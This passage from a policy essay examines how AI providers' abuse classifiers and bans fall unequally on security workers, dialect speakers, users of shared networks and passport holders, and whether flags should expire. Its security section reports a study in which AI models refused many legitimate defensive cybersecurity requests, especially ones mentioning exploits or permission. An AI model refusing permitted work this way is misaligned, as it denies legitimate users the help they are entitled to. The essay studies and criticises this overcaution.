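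To compare false-positive rates, the provider should divide the number of mistaken restrictions in each group by the number of legitimate users in that group. The share of restrictions that are mistakes is a different measure, because it also depends on how common abusers are, as the first example in the section on estimates showed.

About 39,000 users per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between mistaken restriction rates of 0.2% and 0.3%. Reviewers would only need to read the restricted accounts, which would number fewer than 300 if abusers were as rare as in that example.

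When comparing waiting times, the provider must include people who are still waiting. If half of a group regains access after a month and the other half never does, averaging only those who regained access gives a wait of one month. The share of people restored after 30 and 90 days is more informative, as long as people who gave up count as not restored. To compare harm, the provider can ask restricted users what they lost, such as income, study time or files.

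Providers usually know a user's language and country but not their ethnicity. In *How Costly is Noise?*, a study of US mortgage lending, Blattner and Nelson (2021) inferred ethnicity from names and addresses. An AI provider that did the same would create sensitive data that is sometimes wrong. A voluntary survey would be safer, as long as enforcement staff can't see the answers.

### Security workers and heavy users

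*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests to AI models from students defending computer systems in a US competition. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. The refusal rate was highest for requests to help secure a system against attack, at 43.8%, while the models refused no requests to analyse logs.

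Models refused 21.8% of requests from students who said they had permission, compared with 11.6% from students who didn't say so. When Campbell and colleagues rewrote the first group of requests without the statement, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Some of the original gap may exist because people are more likely to mention permission when a request sounds dangerous. The models may also have learned that attackers often claim to be authorised. Security testers therefore need a way to prove permission outside the conversation, which OpenAI's Trusted Access tries to provide.

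The researchers tested three models from 2024, counted vague answers as refusals, and didn't measure flags or bans. The results make it likely that security workers get more false flags, but a provider would have to check its own accounts to learn how many more.

Complaints are weaker evidence. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer on OpenAI's forum describes using Codex to build a tool for exporting account records from their own platform. About a day later, they received a warning for "Cyber Abuse". The developer says OpenAI rejected their appeal without identifying the request or rule behind the warning. OpenAI's staff called the feedback useful and passed it on, but gave no timeline for changes. OpenAI could test for this problem by running ordinary code for exports, backups and logins through its classifier and counting the flags.

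Heavy users can get far more false flags than other users even when the classifier treats every request alike, because they send more requests. A provider should therefore compare error rates per person as well as per request.

### Dialects and second languages

Researchers have studied unequal errors most closely in classifiers for hate speech and toxic language. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which classifiers often mistook African American English for hate speech. The classifiers were also more likely to flag harmless text by mistake when it contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

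The cause of such a gap isn't always obvious. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly labelled 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people as hateful, compared with at most 3.6% for other groups. Among sentences that differed only in the group mentioned, GLM's excess error rate for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of the 13 mistakes involved reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, and the test included such sentences only for some groups.

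Matching sentences helps a provider find out what to fix, but the original gap still harms people who use reclaimed slurs, because they get the false flags. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested several moderation systems on real uses of slurs, about 59% of which were reclaimed. Labelling every use as reclaimed would have been right about 59% of the time, and only two systems did better, after the researchers had steered them towards the task. The paper concludes that the errors fall disproportionately on Black users.

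Signals unrelated to the rules can cause similar problems. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that one emotion classifier's false-positive rate rose from 25% on text with few features of African American English to 60% on text with many. If a provider added "anger" to its abuse score, the score would include the same error.

One possible remedy is to write explicit exceptions into the classifier's policy, which can reduce false positives without retraining the model. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* proposes exceptions with limits, so that abusers can't use them as a general excuse.

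These results don't transfer directly to people who write English as a second language, because their mistakes and phrasing differ from the features of a dialect. A provider could test this group by collecting harmless requests from them, having fluent speakers rewrite each one with the same meaning, and comparing the classifier's scores for the two versions. It should do the same with appeals, because a reviewer may find a fluent explanation more convincing.

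### Shared networks

Many internet providers don't have enough public addresses for everyone, so they put hundreds or thousands of subscribers behind one address, usually without the subscribers knowing. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed studied such addresses at Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attacks and unwanted traffic. Typical levels of automated traffic were almost the same on shared and unshared addresses (4.8% and 4.7%), but Cloudflare's customers limited traffic from shared addresses three times as often.

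Request volume explains part of the gap. Shared addresses send about 16 times as many requests, according to a Cloudflare presentation (2025), so a fixed limit per address will catch them more often. The gap is still unfair to the people behind a shared address, because each limit can slow down hundreds of them for their neighbours' combined traffic.

The burden also varies by region. Giotsas and Fayed found that networks in much of Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia rely heavily on shared IP addresses. An AI provider that treats each address as one person will make more mistakes there. It should detect shared addresses and give them little or no weight in an abuse score, especially when linking new accounts to banned ones.

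### Missing documents and the Russian passport reports

An identity check can clear people quickly, but only if they have the right document. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical, unexpired government photo ID and accepts those from "most countries". It rules out digital and temporary paper IDs, so a refugee with temporary papers could fail for reasons unrelated to misuse. Anthropic allows several attempts and then offers a help form, which gives people better recourse than OpenAI's rule that staff can't override a failed check. Providers should publish how many people fail, by country and type of document, and how many of them later succeed.

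In October 2026, some people said they had lost their accounts because of a valid document. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected complaints from people who said Anthropic had banned them immediately after they uploaded a Russian passport. One was a paying customer living in New Zealand on a four-year visa, and others lived in Georgia and Armenia. According to a letter published by a user in Georgia, Anthropic's automated systems had found "a large number of signals" of policy violations and its staff had confirmed them, but the letter didn't name the violation. Another user reported an unsuccessful appeal.

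Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza's report came out, and Anthropic's published policy on supported countries doesn't mention nationality. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified that nationality alone caused the bans. Meduza found that some people with Chinese passports passed the check, although Anthropic doesn't support China either. That is evidence against a ban on all passports from unsupported countries, but it doesn't rule out different treatment of Russian ones.

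The bans may have other explanations under the published rules. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains that Anthropic bars people in unsupported countries and employees of companies registered there, even if those employees live elsewhere. A Russian in New Zealand who works remotely for a Moscow company would therefore be breaking the rules. Some users may also have opened their accounts while still in Russia, which Anthropic has listed as a reason for a ban after verification. Users who were in Russia when they lost access are a separate case, because the location rule clearly covers them.

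To find out whether a user's passport affects access, Anthropic could compare people who live in the same supported country and have similar accounts but different passports. If Russian passport holders lose access more often, it should check whether their employers or locations explain the gap. A passport doesn't prove where someone lives or works, so a provider that treats it as a warning sign should let the user respond with a visa, a lease or an employment contract.

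### Why thin records produce more mistakes

A provider can also make more mistakes about some people because it knows less about them. Blattner and Nelson studied credit records for 50 million Americans and found that a widely used credit score was 7% worse at predicting missed payments for minority mortgage applicants than for others, and 9% worse for low-income applicants. They included people whom lenders had rejected by checking whether those people later fell behind on other debts, such as car loans.

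Blattner and Nelson then trained separate models for each group, which barely narrowed the gap in precision. About half of that gap came from the records, including short histories and few loans. People with thin files and one or two blemishes were especially hard to assess, according to Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would cut the gap in approval rates roughly in half.

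At a strict threshold, slightly noisier abuse scores can lead to many more wrongful restrictions. Suppose legitimate users in two groups have an average score of 0, and the provider restricts anyone above 3. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 1.2 in the other, the provider wrongly restricts 0.13% of legitimate users in the first group and 0.62% in the second. Those in the second group are more than four times as likely to be restricted, although they behave just as well.

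New and occasional users of AI products have little history, so a single false flag can dominate their record. A better classifier can't supply the missing history, so the provider should collect more evidence before imposing a lasting restriction. For example, it could have someone read the conversation, or switch off risky functions for a few weeks while the user carries on with other work.

Exclusion also keeps credit files thin, because people who can't borrow now don't build the record they need to borrow later. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis." *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* finds that white Americans' credit scores are on average 97 points higher than Black Americans' at age 30 and still 92 points higher at age 60. Unequal wealth could also sustain that gap, so these figures don't isolate the effect of thin files. The mechanism is more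 direct for a banned AI user, whose record stops completely.

### When employers couldn't see criminal records

Even if old flags prolong unequal mistakes, evidence from US hiring suggests that deleting them can backfire. "Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms, although employers can still check later. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), Agan and Starr sent nearly 15,000 fictitious job applications in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. They sent the applications in pairs, one from a white applicant and one from a Black applicant, and randomly gave some applicants a felony conviction.

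Before laws made employers remove the question about criminal records, those that asked it were 62% more likely to call back applicants without a conviction than applicants with one. After they removed it, white applicants' callback advantage over similar Black applicants grew from 7% to 45%. Agan and Starr compared this change with the change at employers that had never asked. They found some evidence that the gap grew both because employers called back fewer Black applicants without convictions and because they called back more white applicants with convictions.

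The same thing could happen when flags expire. Suppose a provider has 10,000 users in each of two countries, and 1,000 users in the first country have an old flag, compared with 100 in the second. Flagged users have a 4% risk of misuse, and everyone else has a 0.5% risk. With the flags, the provider can ask only those 1,100 people for an identity check. Without them, it might judge users by country, estimating an average risk of 0.85% in the first and 0.535% in the second. If it then checks everyone in a country with an average above 0.6%, 9,000 people who never had a flag must prove who they are, while the 100 flagged users in the second country no longer have to.

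This is the most serious fairness objection to erasing flags, but the replies to the Chilean evidence apply here too. An AI provider can see what each user does now, so it has less reason to make guesses about them based on their country. An expiry rule also removes only old flags, while ban-the-box laws initially hid recent convictions too.

Keeping every record can also affect groups unequally. Agan and Starr cite Finlay (2014), which found that open criminal records helped Black people without convictions but seemed to reduce employment among young Black men overall. If one group is falsely flagged more often, a provider that keeps those flags forever will keep adding to that group's disadvantage.

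Later evidence on jobs is mixed. EconoFact reports a finding that ban-the-box laws reduced employment among young Black men without a college degree by 5.1%. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, a US Census Bureau working paper, corrected errors in how the original researchers recorded the laws. After the corrections, one national survey still showed a similar effect, but a much larger one did not. This weakens the evidence about employment but does not affect the results of the callback experiment.

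Agan and Starr suggest combining such laws with stronger enforcement against discrimination, or with incentives to hire people who have records. An AI provider has more control over its own decisions than a government has over employers, so it can remove nationality and language from its abuse score when it introduces expiry. Other signals, such as the user's network, may still reveal nationality or language, so the provider should also compare how often it blocks never-flagged users in each country, or checks their identity, before and after the change. If one group faces more blocks or checks, the provider has started to guess who is risky based on group membership.

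### Moral arguments for and against forgiveness

Measurements can show who bears the mistakes, but a provider also has to decide what it owes each side. A natural starting point is proportionality, which means that a restriction should burden someone no more than the violation and the remaining danger justify. The burden of a permanent ban grows every year, while the violation stays the same and the danger usually falls, so most permanent bans eventually become excessive.

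A provider can justify a permanent ban as a way to prevent harm, rather than as a deserved punishment, only where the danger stays high, as with the most severe violations in the previous section. US guidance on criminal records offers a practical way to judge this. As Agan and Starr explain, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law told employers in 2012 to consider how serious the offence was, how much time had passed and what the job involved. An AI provider can consider the same factors, with the function the user wants in place of the job.

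People also have a claim to be judged on their present conduct. If a restriction should depend on what someone is likely to do now, an old flag should count only if it still helps predict that. Providers can test whether it does. Sometimes it will, because a patient attacker can behave well for two years and a banned user has no present conduct to judge. The same principle limits what may replace the flag, since someone who objects to being judged on a three-year-old mistake has at least as much reason to object to being judged on a passport.

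People who might be harmed by a restored user have the strongest claim against restoring access. They never agreed to take that risk and gain nothing from the user's second chance. A provider shouldn't expose them to serious harm that it can foresee and prevent with reasonable effort. Where the danger is grave, it may therefore refuse to restore access even to someone who has probably changed. This argument weakens as the danger decreases. It doesn't justify withholding translation from a former spammer or keeping a flag that was a mistake.

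Giving people second chances can harm users who never broke a rule, and those users can argue that this is unfair. In Chile, for example, deleting records raised costs for borrowers with clean records. But wrongly flagged users never broke a rule either, and they often lose much more. An extra five-minute check for 9,500 people takes about 790 hours in total, while 300 wrongly flagged people who each lose a tool that saves them an hour a week lose about 15,600 hours in a year. The comparison would change if many of the 9,500 lacked the right documents, because they could lose access too.

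These arguments support letting restrictions expire for most violations, while keeping lasting limits on the functions that could cause grave harm. They also support placing the burden of proof on the provider when it wants to keep a restriction, since it holds the evidence about risk and the user usually can't see it.

### Whether dependence on AI strengthens the duty to offer an exit

Some people now need an AI model to earn a living. If the duty to correct a mistake grows with the harm it causes, a provider owes more to a freelancer who may lose clients than to someone using a chatbot for recipes. Washington's protections for Uber drivers follow similar reasoning, because drivers lose income when they can't use the app.

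The duty requires a company to give users a fair chance to show that it has made a mistake, but the company can still refuse to serve abusers. The objection that users can switch to a competitor, and that a private company doesn't have to serve every customer, is persuasive when switching is easy. It is much less persuasive when an employer requires a particular product, years of work are inside the account, or several providers act on a shared list of banned users.

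Depending on AI doesn't make a user less likely to cause harm, however, since a professional scammer may also rely on it for income. The provider should therefore review dependent users' cases faster and block less of their use, without accepting a higher risk of serious harm. It could let the freelancer export files and continue ordinary writing while a reviewer considers a suspected cyber violation.

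Deciding who depends on a product creates its own fairness problem. If paying business customers move to the front of the queue, a student or an unemployed person looking for work will wait longer, even though either may have fewer alternatives. A better default is to review every case within a short deadline, and sooner for anyone who can point to a specific loss, such as missing a job interview or a client's deadline that week.
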